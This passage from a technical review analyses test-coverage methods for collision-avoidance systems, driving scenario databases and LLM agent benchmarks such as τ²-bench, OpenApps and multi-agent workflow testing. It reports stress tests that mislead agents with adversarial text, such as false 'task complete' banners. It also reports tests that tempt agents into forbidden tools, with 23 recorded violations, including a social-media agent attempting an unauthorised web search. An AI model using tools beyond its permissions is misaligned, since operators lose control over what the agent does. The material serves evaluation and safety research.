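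After reducing two of the attributes to a single bin, they removed combinations that they judged harmless, using two rules. The first excludes aircraft that are too far apart in altitude to collide in the time left. They count a vertical gap of up to 100 feet as a near collision, and their aircraft can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute, which is about 53 feet per second. With $\tau$ seconds to go, the largest gap that can still lead to a near collision is

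$$h_{\max}(\tau)=\min(1500,\;100+53.3\,\tau)\ \text{feet}.$$

Ten seconds before the closest approach, the limit is 633 feet, so the rule excludes a gap of 1,000 feet. At about 26 seconds or more before the closest approach, it excludes nothing. The second rule removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically, for example because the lower one is descending.

The rules leave 76,416 combinations. The first removes about a fifth of the 192,000 and the second removes half of the rest.

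Stefani and colleagues write that this reduction keeps every safety-relevant combination, but the second rule seems to discard some. For example, if an aircraft is 50 feet below another and descending at 300 feet per minute five seconds before the closest approach, the gap grows to 75 feet, which is still a near collision by their threshold. The rule removes this case because the aircraft are moving apart.

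They then checked 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations against the list:

| | Before the two rules | After the two rules |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations | 192,000 | 76,416 |
| Covered by the data | 6,455 | 2,001 |
| **Coverage** | **3.36%** | **2.62%** |

Coverage fell because the rules had removed 4,454 of the 6,455 combinations in the data, more than two thirds. Much of the earlier simulation time had gone to situations that the researchers now considered harmless. The low figure is unsurprising, since nobody had designed those simulations to cover the ODD. Nearly two million rows fell into a few thousand bins, which shows that the size of a data set is a poor guide to its coverage.

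The most useful output is the list of the 74,415 combinations missing from the data. An engineer can translate each one back into altitudes, speeds and times, then simulate it. Covering them all would take fewer than 74,415 simulations, because a single encounter passes through many bins as the aircraft approach each other. Stefani and colleagues propose repeating the process until coverage reaches 100%, but they haven't yet done so for VerticalCAS.

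### The largest cut

The paper's abstract reports that the method reduces the space by roughly 60%, but that figure covers only the two rules. Reducing two attributes to one bin each had already removed 99.7% of the original combinations, and that step is less well justified than the altitude limit, which is based on physics.

The researchers dropped the previous advice because it doesn't describe the positions or movements of the aircraft, and they wanted to check whether the system gives suitable advice for each geometry. But the previous advice is an input, meant to keep the system from switching back and forth between "climb" and "descend", so the system may respond differently to the same geometry depending on what it advised a second earlier. Counting a geometry as covered after a test with one kind of previous advice assumes that the result would hold for the other eight. If the system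 handled an encounter well after "climb" but badly after "descend", the report could still list that geometry as covered.

Stefani and colleagues reduced the other aircraft's vertical speed to a single bin because it flew level in all the simulations. This fits the list of obligations to the available data, but the ODD in the paper includes vertical speeds of up to 3,200 feet per minute for both aircraft. The first rule also depends on this choice. Their instructions for the case where both aircraft can change altitude at full speed imply that the largest dangerous gap ten seconds before the closest approach is 1,167 feet instead of 633. A combination that they excluded as physically harmless can therefore become dangerous once the other aircraft can climb or descend.

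The data would cover at most about 0.1% of the original 55,296,000 combinations, even if every geometry in the data had occurred with all nine kinds of previous advice. Leaving attributes out is often reasonable, and this kind of work requires it. But the resulting percentage doesn't show what the engineers left out, so an outsider should read the list of dropped attributes before the coverage figure.

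### Adding frequencies

The VerticalCAS study addresses only completeness. A follow-up, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), adds representativeness. For each attribute, the method first requires data in every bin, then compares the frequencies in the data with a target distribution.

They use two measures of the difference. Applied to the airline's test and deployment mixes, these are the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$ and Cramér's $V$:

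$$D=\sum_s P_{\text{deploy}}(s)\ln\frac{P_{\text{deploy}}(s)}{P_{\text{test}}(s)},\qquad V=\sqrt{\sum_s\frac{\big(P_{\text{test}}(s)-P_{\text{deploy}}(s)\big)^2}{P_{\text{deploy}}(s)}}.$$

Both $D$ and $V$ are zero when the distributions are identical. For the 90/10 test and the 60/40 deployment, $D$ is 0.31 and $V$ is 0.61. The researchers' scales would rate these values as "poor" and "fail", although the test covers both kinds of request.

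Here are their results for the vertical system, from simulations they had also run in earlier work:

| Attribute | Bins covered | $D$ | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in altitude | 89.65% | 1.04 (fail) | 0.17 (good) |
| Own vertical speed | 64.35% | 1.55 (fail) | 0.24 (moderate) |
| Time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.001 (excellent) |

These coverage scores are far higher than 2.62% mainly because they treat each attribute separately. Data can include nearly every altitude and every number of seconds while missing most combinations of the two. (The researchers used 100 bins for each attribute, so a simple share of covered bins would be a whole percentage. The 89.65% must come from some other way of counting.)

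The altitude data cover most of the range but cluster within about 500 feet of the other aircraft, whereas the target distribution spreads over 2,800 feet in each direction. The "fail" rating results partly from that target, which the researchers chose from expert knowledge and assumptions. They acknowledge that real encounters also cluster at small differences in altitude. The rating measures how far the simulations differ from assumed distributions, which the researchers recommend replacing with records of real flights.

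The two measures give different results for altitude because $D$ is very sensitive to empty bins. If the target includes a condition that the data lack, the formula divides by zero, so the researchers give each empty bin a probability of one in a million. The choice of this value can change the rating. Suppose the airline's test matches deployment except that it omits group bookings, which make up 5% of use. With the researchers' value, $D$ is 0.49 and the rating is "poor". With one in a thousand, $D$ is 0.15 and the rating is "good". The researchers therefore fix the value and publish it, and anyone repeating the calculation needs it.

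They also tried the chi-squared test, a standard check of whether data fit a distribution, which EASA mentions as an option. The test rejected even the nearly perfect distribution of times, because with so much data it detects differences too small to matter.

### Coverage of a scenario database

Many developers collect scenarios from recorded traffic and build tests from them. De Gelder and colleagues separately measure how much of the ODD the collected scenarios cover and how much of the relevant content in the recordings they capture.

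For the ODD, they sort scenarios into categories, such as a car cutting in, and attach tags, such as the presence of a truck. They then choose a number $n$ of examples that they want for each combination of tag and category. If $N(l,c)$ is the number of scenarios in category $c$ with tag $l$, coverage is

$$\text{Coverage}_{\text{tag}}(n)=\frac{1}{n\,|L|\,|C|}\sum_{l\in L}\sum_{c\in C}\min\big(n,N(l,c)\big),$$

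where $|L|$ and $|C|$ are the numbers of tags and categories. Suppose there are two of each, and the four combinations have 25, 10, 4 and 0 scenarios. For $n=10$, coverage is $(10+10+4+0)/40=60\%$. The 15 surplus scenarios of the first combination don't make up for the missing ones elsewhere.

De Gelder and colleagues tried this on HighD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, from which they extracted over 200,000 scenarios in 10 categories. The 18 tags gave 180 combinations, each with at least 12 examples, so coverage for $n=10$ was 100%. But the tags describe only the type, position, speed and movement of vehicles, not weather, light or road layout, so this result would be of little use to the maker of a town shuttle.

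For the second question, they calculated that about 75% of the recorded time belonged to at least one scenario. In the remaining quarter, no other vehicle was doing anything that fitted the ten categories. Adding a category for driving without a vehicle ahead would raise the figure to 100%. The researchers point out that two broad categories, "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", would also give 100% while capturing almost nothing of interest. False detections by the software that identifies scenarios also raise the figure, and missed scenarios lower it.

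De Gelder and colleagues use "completeness" to mean that data have no missing values, which is not how EASA uses it, so readers of any coverage report need to check which meaning applies. They also leave open how to measure how much of the conditions of actual use an ODD covers. Tests could cover the shuttle's entire ODD and still include none of the town's dark winter evenings if the ODD excludes them.

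### What one test in a bin can show

In the VerticalCAS study, a bin counts as covered after a single data point. If a system fails 20% of the time within a bin, one test has an 80% chance of passing. Ruling out a 20% failure rate with 95% confidence would take 14 independent passes, or over a million tests across all 76,416 combinations. De Gelder and colleagues allow for this by letting the user choose $n$, but they don't settle what it should be.

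Larger bins reduce the work and raise the coverage figure, but they can also leave dangerous gaps undetected, as Stefani and colleagues accept. They propose smaller bins where the system's advice matters most for safety, but in their case study they kept all the bins for each attribute the same size. The altitude bins are 30 feet, slightly less than the height of an Airbus A320. An outsider can at least ask for the coverage figure at several bin sizes, which is easy to calculate from the same data.

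Counting every bin equally can direct effort towards situations that almost never occur. Stefani and colleagues would let developers leave out very unlikely combinations if the certification authority agrees. Completeness then depends on estimated frequencies, which may be least reliable for rare events.

Bins also divide the domain in engineers' terms, so a neural network may represent two situations in the same bin very differently. This is a form of Ryan and McDermid's objection to ODDs. Stefani and colleagues reply that their method checks whether developers have tested the operating conditions they must account for, and that others should measure coverage of the network's internal representations separately.

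Stefani and colleagues also make clear that exercising a region doesn't show that the system behaves correctly in it. A system could give the wrong advice in every one of the 76,416 combinations and still reach 100% coverage. Even a test that checks the advice may miss a fault. They cite a model by Voas, in which a test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty part, the fault disturbs the program's state, and the disturbance reaches the output. Covering a bin meets only the first of these conditions. As a next step, they suggest planting faults and checking whether the tests in each bin detect them. If the tests in a bin missed most of the planted faults, passing those tests would be weak evidence that the system works there.

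## Writing down the deployment context of an AI agent

An engineer describing the shuttle's domain can start from ISO's list of road, weather and traffic attributes. An airline needs different attributes to describe its agent's deployment context, because road type and rainfall don't apply to a refund dispute. They must cover the users and their requests, the agent's tools and permissions, the data it reads, any other agents it deals with, and the people who oversee it.

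### Khlaaf's five categories

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a report for the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) proposed extending the ODD from cars to AI systems in general. Khlaaf had general-purpose models such as GPT-3 and Claude in mind. The report's taxonomy has five categories.

| Category | Examples from the taxonomy | For the airline's agent |
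|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | 17 fields, including health, law and transport | Transport |
| Users and agents | End users, people whose data the system uses, nine roles for a human in the loop | Passengers, staff who approve large refunds |
| Vector | Data, model, software, interface, maintenance | Booking tools, chat window |
| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, language, religion | A passenger who writes in German or uses a wheelchair |
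| Assets | Data, money, computing resources, staff | Passenger records, the airline's money |

Khlaaf argues that evaluating the risk and safety of a general model is "intractable" without a stated domain, because the model has too many applications. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for certifying a generic vehicle. Khlaaf likewise wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a model, because the same risk can have different causes and consequences in different uses.

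This argument is convincing for failure rates, which mean little without a population of situations, but testers can find faults without an ODD, for example by getting a model to reveal another customer's address.

The taxonomy consists of headings, with no ranges of values and no rule for deciding whether a situation is inside the domain. If one version of the airline's agent may refund 50 euros and another may refund 5,000, both have the same entries in the table. This is partly because Khlaaf designed the taxonomy for risk assessment, where a list of assets helps an analyst think of what could be harmed but doesn't describe operating conditions. Khlaaf calls the categories a baseline and encourages organisations to add their own.

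### A job description for an agent

*Agentic Problem Frames* (Park, 2026) compares an agent without a written role to a well-educated recruit who starts work without guidance. As a remedy, the paper proposes a five-part "Agentic Job Description" and fills one in for an assistant that books business trips.

| Part | Entry for the travel assistant |
|---|---|
| Mission | A complete itinerary with little effort from the traveller |
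| Workplace | The traveller, company email and calendars, and the booking systems of airlines, railways and hotels |
| Scope | May make temporary bookings and draft payments within company limits, and must block unauthorised business-class travel |
| Operational context | Meeting schedule, travel rules, past preferences and available tools |
| Evaluation method | The e-ticket arrives by email, and the traveller approves the itinerary |

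The scheme builds on the software theorist Michael Jackson's theory of problem frames, which describes a program by the changes it should bring about in the world. For example, the requirement for a lift controller is that the lift arrives at the right floor. The controller's specification is to send the right signal, and whether that meets the requirement depends on facts about the motors and cables.

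Park also adopts Jackson's distinction between causal domains, which follow fixed rules, and biddable domains, which are mostly people and can refuse requests. The airline's agent can change a date in the database, but it can only ask a passenger to accept a fee. A test specification therefore needs fault rates for the database and some model of how passengers respond.

Some of Park's entries are precise enough for software to check, such as the arrival of an e-ticket, but others are not, such as the requirement that the assistant show "senior-level professionalism". Park also presents an equation as proof that repeated checking makes an agent reliable. But the paper doesn't define how the sequence in the equation converges, so the equation expresses a goal and doesn't show that agents reach it. The two case studies are conceptual, and Park reports no experiments.

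### Permitted worlds and autonomy envelopes

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) defines the domain as a set of permitted world states, as Shakeri does for vehicles, and requires it to be certified. Each state is described along five dimensions. The physical, perceptual and contextual dimensions come from earlier work on ODDs and cover things like obstacles, working sensors and the time of day. The paper adds governance, which includes authorisations, and social context, which includes privacy. In its example, a robot in a care home has to visit three residents. The robot could physically enter Room 15, but a clinical procedure is under way there, so the room is outside the domain.

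They also define an autonomy envelope, which limits what the agent may do in its current state:

$$\mathcal{E}(\hat w)=(L,\Pi,H).$$

Here $\hat w$ is the system's estimate of the world state, $L$ the level of autonomy, $\Pi$ the set of permitted actions and tools, and $H$ the longest the agent may continue before a checkpoint. Two situations inside the domain can have different envelopes. For example, the airline could let its agent pay a refund on its own when the receipt and the database agree, but only draft one for staff when they conflict.

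The check for whether a state is inside the domain is deterministic, so the same estimate always gives the same verdict. This makes decisions easier to audit, but they can still be wrong. If the agent reads an outdated copy of the database, the software may treat the records as matching and permit a refund it should have stopped.

The proposal has three layers of checks. A user layer compares the agent's plan with the user's intent and the applicable rules, an operational layer checks the world state, and a functional layer controls execution. Each layer has an assume-guarantee contract, like those in ScenicProver, which assumes that the previous layer succeeded. If each layer succeeds 99% of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded, the system is safe about 97% of the time.

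Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet estimate these probabilities well for language-model agents. The steps of a run depend on each other, and layers that use the same language model may fail together. The probabilities also have to be estimated again when the model is replaced. Turning a user's intent or a company's policy into something software can verify is another open problem. Their definition of a domain is exact, but an airline would still have to write the condition that decides which states belong to the domain.

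### Test environments as partial specifications

Developers of agent benchmarks have already written much of what such a description needs, because a simulated environment cannot run without it. τ²-bench (Barres et al.) is one example. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie et al., 2024) introduced an environment for agents that operate a phone. *IntellAgent* (Levi and Kadar, 2025) generates customer-service conversations from an agent's written instructions, and *OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su et al., 2025) varies the look and content of simple apps.

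| Environment | Fixed | Sampled or varied | Unstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, telecom | Policy document, tools, databases | Combination of faults, customer's persona | How often real callers have each combination |
| AndroidWorld | Phone model, Android version, date, app versions | Names, numbers, times and texts within each task | How often people ask for each task |
| IntellAgent | Agent's instructions, tools, structure of the database | Policies involved, difficulty, request, records | How often the policies come up together in real conversations |
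| OpenApps | Six apps, 15 tasks | Eight versions of appearance or content | How common each version is in use |

The airline part of τ²-bench is closest to the running example. It has a policy document, six tools that read data and six that change it, and a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. People wrote its tasks individually, whereas a program generates the telecom tasks. Each telecom fault comes with code that creates the problem, code that solves it, and a test of whether the phone works again. The generator takes at most one fault from each of 15 groups, so it can't combine faults that exclude each other. It also checks that each task remains unsolved until every step of the solution is complete.

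In the telecom tasks, the customer also has tools and may have to switch off airplane mode when the agent asks. Success rates were 18 percentage points lower for GPT-4.1 and 25 points lower for o4-mini than when the agent controlled all the tools itself. A specification should therefore list each tool and who can use it.

The simulated customer's persona also affects results. Agents tended to do better with an office administrator who is comfortable with phones than with a retired librarian who gets flustered by technical terms. When the customer had no persona, results were often about as low as with the librarian, or lower, so leaving the persona blank didn't produce an average customer.

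A simulated user may not behave as described, even if the description is complete. Barres and colleagues had people review 100 airline conversations and found mistakes by the simulated customer in 47 of them, including 13 in which the mistake made the task impossible. The simulated telecom customer made mistakes in only 16% of conversations, probably because its tools restricted what it could do.

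AndroidWorld turns 116 task templates into a practically unlimited number of tests. One template is to send a given message to a given phone number. Software fills in both from a random seed, then checks the phone's message database. To make the tests repeatable, every run starts with the date and time set to 15 October 2023 at 15:34, and the apps need no login. This is sensible, but it also means that an agent that always fails at login screens loses no points. *MAPLE* (2026) calls AndroidWorld the standard test for accurate use of a phone's screen and apps.

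### Frequencies guessed by a language model

IntellAgent is the only one of the four designed to represent which conditions occur together. A language model extracts a list of policies from the agent's instructions, rates the difficulty of each, and scores every pair from 1 to 10 for how likely both are to come up in one conversation. To create a test, the software picks a total difficulty and a starting policy, both uniformly at random. It then moves randomly from policy to policy, favouring pairs with high scores, until the difficulties of the chosen policies add up to the total.

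Suppose the current policy concerns changes to a booking, and three possible next policies have scores of 9 (identity checks), 3 (cancellations) and 1 (travel insurance). The software picks one with probability proportional to its score, which gives 69%, 23% and 8%. Because scores run from 1 to 10, no option can be more than ten times as likely as another at this step, even if real passengers bring it up a thousand times as often.

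Levi and Kadar write that this sampling follows real-world distributions, but a language model estimates the scores. They leave the use of real conversations to future work.

The IntellAgent paper reports that its results correlate closely with those of the original τ-bench. Across six models, the correlation was 0.98 for the airline and 0.92 for a shop. But the success rates differed considerably. Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 46% of the τ-bench airline tasks and 70% of IntellAgent's. The generated tests were therefore good for ranking these models, but an airline that wanted to forecast its own failures would get very different estimates from the two benchmarks.

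### What happens when the apps change

OpenApps uses files to specify the complete starting state of each app, including its colours, fonts and data. Ullrich and colleagues used these files to test seven agents on simple tasks, such as adding milk to a to-do list, in more than 10,000 runs. They varied the apps by introducing a dark theme, a hard-to-read font, German text, very long descriptions and text meant to mislead the agent, such as a banner with a false notice that the task was complete.

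The average success rate of one small model, Kimi-VL, ranged from 63% in its best version of the apps to 4% in its worst. Stronger agents also varied a lot on individual tasks. For example, Claude 4 Sonnet's success rate at sending a message ranged from 75% to 20%, and GPT-4o's from 42% to 0%. The averages leave out tasks that an agent failed in every version and come from only three random seeds per task, but a drop from 63% to 4% is too large to be chance.

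The conditions that lowered performance differed between agents. A dark theme lowered the success rate of UI-TARS, which works only from screenshots, while Kimi-VL had the most trouble with German and with adversarial text. A list of attributes chosen for one agent's specification may therefore not suit another agent.

Newer models are also sensitive to such changes. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro in DigiWorld, a set of 15 realistic phone apps. They varied the stored data, the visual theme and the starting screen, among other things. Changing one factor at a time shifted success rates by roughly 9 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the factor.

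They also showed why a fixed starting state is a weakness. They recorded successful runs by a strong model on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, and wrote a script that repeats the same clicks without looking at the screen. The script scored 71.1%, slightly more than the 70.6% of the model it copied. If a model succeeds at a task with probability $p$, and the script can copy any success from $k$ attempts, the script's expected success rate on that task is

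$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

For $p=0.5$ and three attempts, this is 87.5%. In DigiWorld, where the starting state changes, the script scored 6.9% and the model scored 45.7%.

DigiWorld has over 3.2 million configurations, too many for people to inspect, so software removes impossible ones, such as a transfer from an account without enough money, and those in which the task is already complete. D'Oro and colleagues draw the tests from the rest.

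### A specification for the airline's agent

Scenic needs only a suitable library to describe a new kind of world. *Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2025) uses it for football training in mixed reality, with a library of teammates, opponents and actions such as passing the ball. Scenic's geometry is useful for football but not for tasks such as refunds. To describe an airline agent's world, Scenic would need a library of passengers, bookings, tools and fare rules.

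The program below shows what a specification could look like with such a library. It uses a hypothetical language in the style of Scenic, and all the probabilities are invented.

```
model airline.service            # passengers, bookings, tools, fare rules
# User
language = Discrete({"English": 0.8, "German": 0.2})
patience = DiscreteRange(4, 12)  # messages before the passenger gives up
# Request
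request = Discrete({"change": 0.6, "refund": 0.4})
# Records, in euros
receipt_fare = Range(40, 900)
gap = Range(5, 100) if request == "refund" else 0
database_fare = receipt_fare - gap
# Tool faults
lookup = Discrete({"works": 0.95, "times out once": 0.05})
# Permissions
tools = ["look_up", "change_booking", "refund", "hand_over"]
refund_limit = 200               # larger refunds go to a person
# Constraint on the test case
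require database_fare > 0
# Checks on the run
check total_refunded <= refund_limit
check passenger_agreed before change_booking
```

Two draws from this program might be:

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Language | English | German |
| Patience | 9 messages | 5 messages |
| Request | Booking change | Refund |
| Fare on the receipt | €310 | €184 |
| Fare in the database | €310 | €142 |
| Lookup tool | Works | Times out once |

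About 46% of draws have the same language, request and tool status as case A. Only about 0.4% match case B on all three, so a thousand tests would include roughly four like it. An airline worried about such cases could raise their probability and then weight the results to correct the score.

The `require` line removes impossible records, such as a 50-euro receipt with a gap of 80 euros. It discards about 2% of the refunds, which lowers their share of the tests from 40% to about 39.5%. A run that violates a `check` line, however, stays in the results and counts as a failure by the agent.

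In case B, the agent has to retry the lookup, notice that the fares differ and resolve the difference within five messages. Both fares are below the limit, so the agent could pay the wrong one and still pass both checks. The author still has to add a rule for which record takes precedence.

The program also leaves out the passenger's words. A language model would have to write them, so the model's version and instructions belong in the specification too. The program treats the passenger's language and request as independent, but if the German website has a confusing refund page, German speakers may ask for refunds more often. The author would then need a separate probability of a refund request for each language.

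### Attributes that are hard to define

**Ambiguous requests.** Whether a request is ambiguous depends on the records as well as the wording. "Change my Friday flight" is clear if the passenger has one flight on Friday and ambiguous if there are two. In Park's example, an employee asks an assistant to prepare for a business trip to Busan next week. The request omits most of the details, but the assistant can find many of them in the calendar and the company's travel rules. The airline could therefore define one kind of ambiguity as a request that matches more than one booking, and a program can count the matching bookings. This definition misses other kinds of ambiguity, such as when a passenger writes "I want my money back" but would accept a voucher.

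**Manipulative users.** A test author can give the simulated passenger a dishonest goal. In one of IntellAgent's generated cases, a customer who is changing an address also asks about a spouse's order and claims to have authority to see it. The agent should refuse, because the policy forbids requests about other users. In deployment, the airline sees the same words without knowing the motive, and an honest spouse might write them too. A program can detect that a request concerns somebody else's record but not that the passenger is being manipulative, so the airline will find it much easier to put manipulative passengers into a test than to measure how common they are.

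**Long sessions.** The agent partly determines how many messages a session contains. A confused agent asks more questions and has longer conversations. If the tester keeps only sessions of more than 30 messages, each agent gets a different set of tests, as the two versions of the shuttle's software did when one of them froze before the junction. The author can instead vary things the agent doesn't control, such as how many problems the customer has or how much earlier conversation the agent starts with. The telecom tasks in τ²-bench contain two to nine faults each. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini succeeded on almost none of the tasks that needed more than seven actions.

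**Tools added after release.** Park wants agents to receive the descriptions of their tools while running, so the list can change without a new version of the agent. A specification may then become wrong after it is written. If the airline adds a tool that issues vouchers, the agent could give a passenger a 500-euro voucher without violating the check on `total_refunded`, although the airline would lose about as much as it would from a refund. A closed list of tools avoids this, since a new tool is outside the domain until somebody adds and tests it. The airline could also define its limits by what tools do, with one limit for everything that gives away money, but someone would still have to classify each new tool correctly.

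### Attributes a program can check and attributes someone must judge

Many attributes have one version that a program can read from the records and another that requires judgement.

| Subject | A program can check | A person or model must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Request | How many bookings match it | Whether the wording is ambiguous |
| User | Whether the booking belongs to someone else | Whether the user is trying to deceive the agent |
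| Consent | Whether a confirmation came before the change | Whether the passenger understood the change |
| Session | Number of messages and tool calls | Whether the passenger changed their mind |

A program can also check only what the environment records. The original τ-bench compares the final state of the database with the correct one. Levi and Kadar point out that this can't show whether the agent asked for the user's consent, because the database is the same either way. Their framework, IntellAgent, uses a language model to read the conversation, and all the models they tested as agents had difficulty with consent policies. A program could partly check for consent if the airline's software recorded a click on a "confirm" button.

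Judged attributes are particularly unreliable for estimating how often a condition occurs. Suppose 20 of 1,000 passengers are manipulative, and a language model that reads the conversations classifies 90% of both manipulative and honest passengers correctly. It would flag 18 manipulative passengers and 98 honest ones, so the airline would conclude that 11.6% of its passengers are manipulative, when the true figure is 2%.

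If the airline knows the judge's error rates, it can correct the estimate:

$$\frac{0.116-0.10}{0.90-0.10}=0.02.$$

To measure a judge model's error rates, people have to label a sample of conversations themselves, and they may disagree about what counts as manipulation. A specification that includes a judged attribute therefore needs to state the judge's instructions, model version and measured error rates. A checkable version of the attribute, where one exists, is usually better, even if it captures only part of the idea.

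### Sampling tests and proving guarantees

The airline's program specifies how to draw tests. Related research uses formal descriptions of the world for proofs about AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

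Proving that an agent behaves correctly requires a much more complete description of its deployment context than testing it does. To test the agent, the airline needs software that can generate plausible passengers one at a time. To prove that every passenger receives the right refund, it would need a model of everything passengers might write and every way records can be wrong. If the sampling program omits forged receipts, the score doesn't measure how the agent handles them, and an outsider can see the omission in the list of conditions. With a world model that omits them, the airline may still be able to prove that the agent always pays correctly, but the result holds only if no receipts are forged.

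Bensalem and colleagues take a position between the two. They use "guarantee" to mean a lower bound on a probability, because they consider a yes-or-no certificate for a whole language-model agent ill-defined. They would still prefer such a certificate where it is achievable.

Engineers can prove that the agent will follow some of the airline's rules. If every payment passes through a small program that rejects any total above 200 euros, they can prove that the agent never exceeds the limit, whatever the passenger writes and whatever the language model does. The proof doesn't require a model of passengers, but it assumes that the agent has no other way to give away money, and the new voucher tool would make that assumption false.

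## What coverage measurements of agent tests have found

An airline that lists the tools its agent may use has also listed things to test. Researchers began computing test coverage for agents from such lists in 2026. They count different things, and only some checked whether tests with higher coverage found more faults.

### Tools, hand-offs and restrictions

In *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) count the parts of a declared multi-agent workflow. Their software reads the source code and builds a graph of agents and tools. The links show which tools each agent may use, which it may not use, and which other agents it can hand a conversation to.

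The main example is an airline help desk that OpenAI publishes as sample code. A triage agent receives each message and passes it to either an agent that answers questions or one that changes seats. Each of those two agents has one tool and can hand the conversation back.

| What the tests must exercise | In the example | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Triage, questions, seats | 3 |
| Allowed tool uses | Questions agent looks up answers, seats agent changes seats | 2 |
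| Restrictions | Triage may use neither tool, and the other two may not use each other's | 4 |
| Hand-offs | From triage to each of the others, and back | 4 |
| **Total** | | **13** |

For each obligation, a language model writes a user message that doesn't name the tool or agent. Software then checks the record of the run for the intended event. If the event didn't happen, the model receives the record and writes another message, for up to five attempts in total.

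One test in another workflow was meant to trigger a hand-off to a Spanish-speaking assistant. In the first three runs, the message asked for help in Spanish, but the general assistant answered instead of handing over. The hand-off took place in the fourth run, when the message suggested connecting the user to someone who could assist in Spanish. The workflow is supposed to hand over whenever the user prefers Spanish, so the first three runs arguably showed a fault, but the coverage figure counts the hand-off as covered.

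Restrictions have to be tested differently. If the questions agent handles a thousand conversations about baggage and never changes a seat, that doesn't show it would refuse to change one, because nothing in those conversations gave it a reason to try. Kahani and Bagherzadeh therefore count a restriction as tested only if the record contains explicit evidence, such as a blocked call or a refusal. In their experiment, the language model wrote messages to tempt each agent into using a forbidden tool, and a stand-in for the tool recorded and blocked any attempt.

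They applied the method to ten workflows:

| | Obligations | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed tool uses | 65 | 45 (69%) |
| Hand-offs | 41 | 31 (76%) |
| Restrictions | 248 | 23 attempted violations (9%) |

Together with 49 agents to reach, these make 403 obligations. (The paper's abstract has 54 of 75 tool uses and 36 of 48 hand-offs, but those figures would bring the total to 420, so the detailed results above are probably the right ones.)

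The 23 violations are failures by the agents, so the 9% isn't a coverage figure. In one of them, a request for recent viral posts led a social-media agent to try a web search it wasn't allowed to make. For the other 225 restrictions, the agents didn't make the forbidden call, even after up to five messages tempting them to. That is some evidence that the agents respect these restrictions, though a more persistent user might get them to break one.

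The 9% also depends heavily on one workflow, which has 12 agents and 12 tools. In all ten workflows, every pairing of an agent with a tool is either allowed or restricted, so the number of restrictions grows quickly as agents and tools are added. The 12-agent workflow contributes 132 of the 248 restrictions but only six violations. Without it, the rate is 17 in 116, or about 15%.

Some of the tool uses counted as uncovered were listed by mistake. Of the 20 that the tests never produced, 11 came from an investment workflow, where many of the listed tools were actually hand-offs that the testing software couldn't call. Someone who saw only the 69% coverage figure might think the tests were worse than they were.

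Each result comes from a single run with a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. The researchers also made a tool return garbled data, which the agent sometimes turned into a plausible answer. These runs still passed because the test checked only that the agent called the tool, replied without crashing and didn't show the user a raw error message. To find out whether their tests catch faults, the researchers would need to damage a workflow on purpose and rerun the tests, which they left for future work.

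### A full grid and seven planted defects

Yadav (2026), in *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, ran an experiment of this kind on the airline agent from τ²-bench. A language model extracted 30 requirements from the airline's policy and wrote three tests for each: an ordinary case, an edge case, and a case adversarial in form but harmless. These tests filled all 90 cells of the grid.

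Yadav then made seven versions of the agent, each with one defect, and ran the 90 generated tests and the benchmark's 50 hand-written tasks on each version. A set of tests counted as detecting a defect if its pass rate fell by more than 10 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval for the drop excluded zero. The generated tests detected one of the seven defects, and the hand-written tasks detected none.

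Most of this follows from arithmetic. A test that the agent already fails can't reveal that it has become worse. If $b$ of the tests that exercise the damaged part passed before the damage, and the whole set has $N$ tests, those tests can lower the pass rate by at most

$$\frac{b}{N}.$$

When Yadav removed the tool for cancelling reservations, 12 of the 90 tests depended on it, and the intact agent had passed eight of them. All eight now failed. But $8/90$ is 8.9%, so even the complete loss of cancellations couldn't push the average past the 10-point threshold. These are the results for the full grid:

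| Defect | Tests that exercise the damaged part | Largest drop they can cause | Actual drop in the pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24-hour cancellation rule deleted | 0 | 0 points | 4 points |
| One policy condition reversed | 3 | 2 points | 0 points |
| Cancellation tool removed | 12 | 9 points | 8 points |
| Tool parameter renamed | Not traceable | – | 10 points |
| Agent always transfers to a human | 9 | 10 points | **14 points (detected)** |
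| Policy cut to its first 40% | 51 | 49 points | 2 points |
| Conversation history cut to four turns | Not traceable | – | Rose by 4 points |

The hand-written tasks were even more misleading when the cancellation tool was missing. The agent failed all three cancellation tasks it had previously passed, but its total score rose from 25 to 27 out of 50 because results on unrelated tasks happened to improve.

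The first row shows that the grid covered every requirement on its list but still missed part of the policy. It had no test for the 24-hour cancellation rule because the language model hadn't extracted that rule as a requirement.

Tests can exercise a damaged part of the policy without detecting the damage. When Yadav deleted the last 60% of the policy, the pass rate fell by only two points, even though more than half of the tests exercised something affected by the cut. The agent may have guessed sensible rules for an airline, or the tests may not have checked the details that depended on the missing text.

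The one defect that the grid caught affected far more than the tests linked to it. An agent that always transfers customers to a human can fail at almost any request, whether or not the test mentions transfers. Yadav repeated this part of the experiment with an online shop. None of the hand-written tasks in that sample were linked to transfers, but they still detected the defect, with a drop of 17 points.

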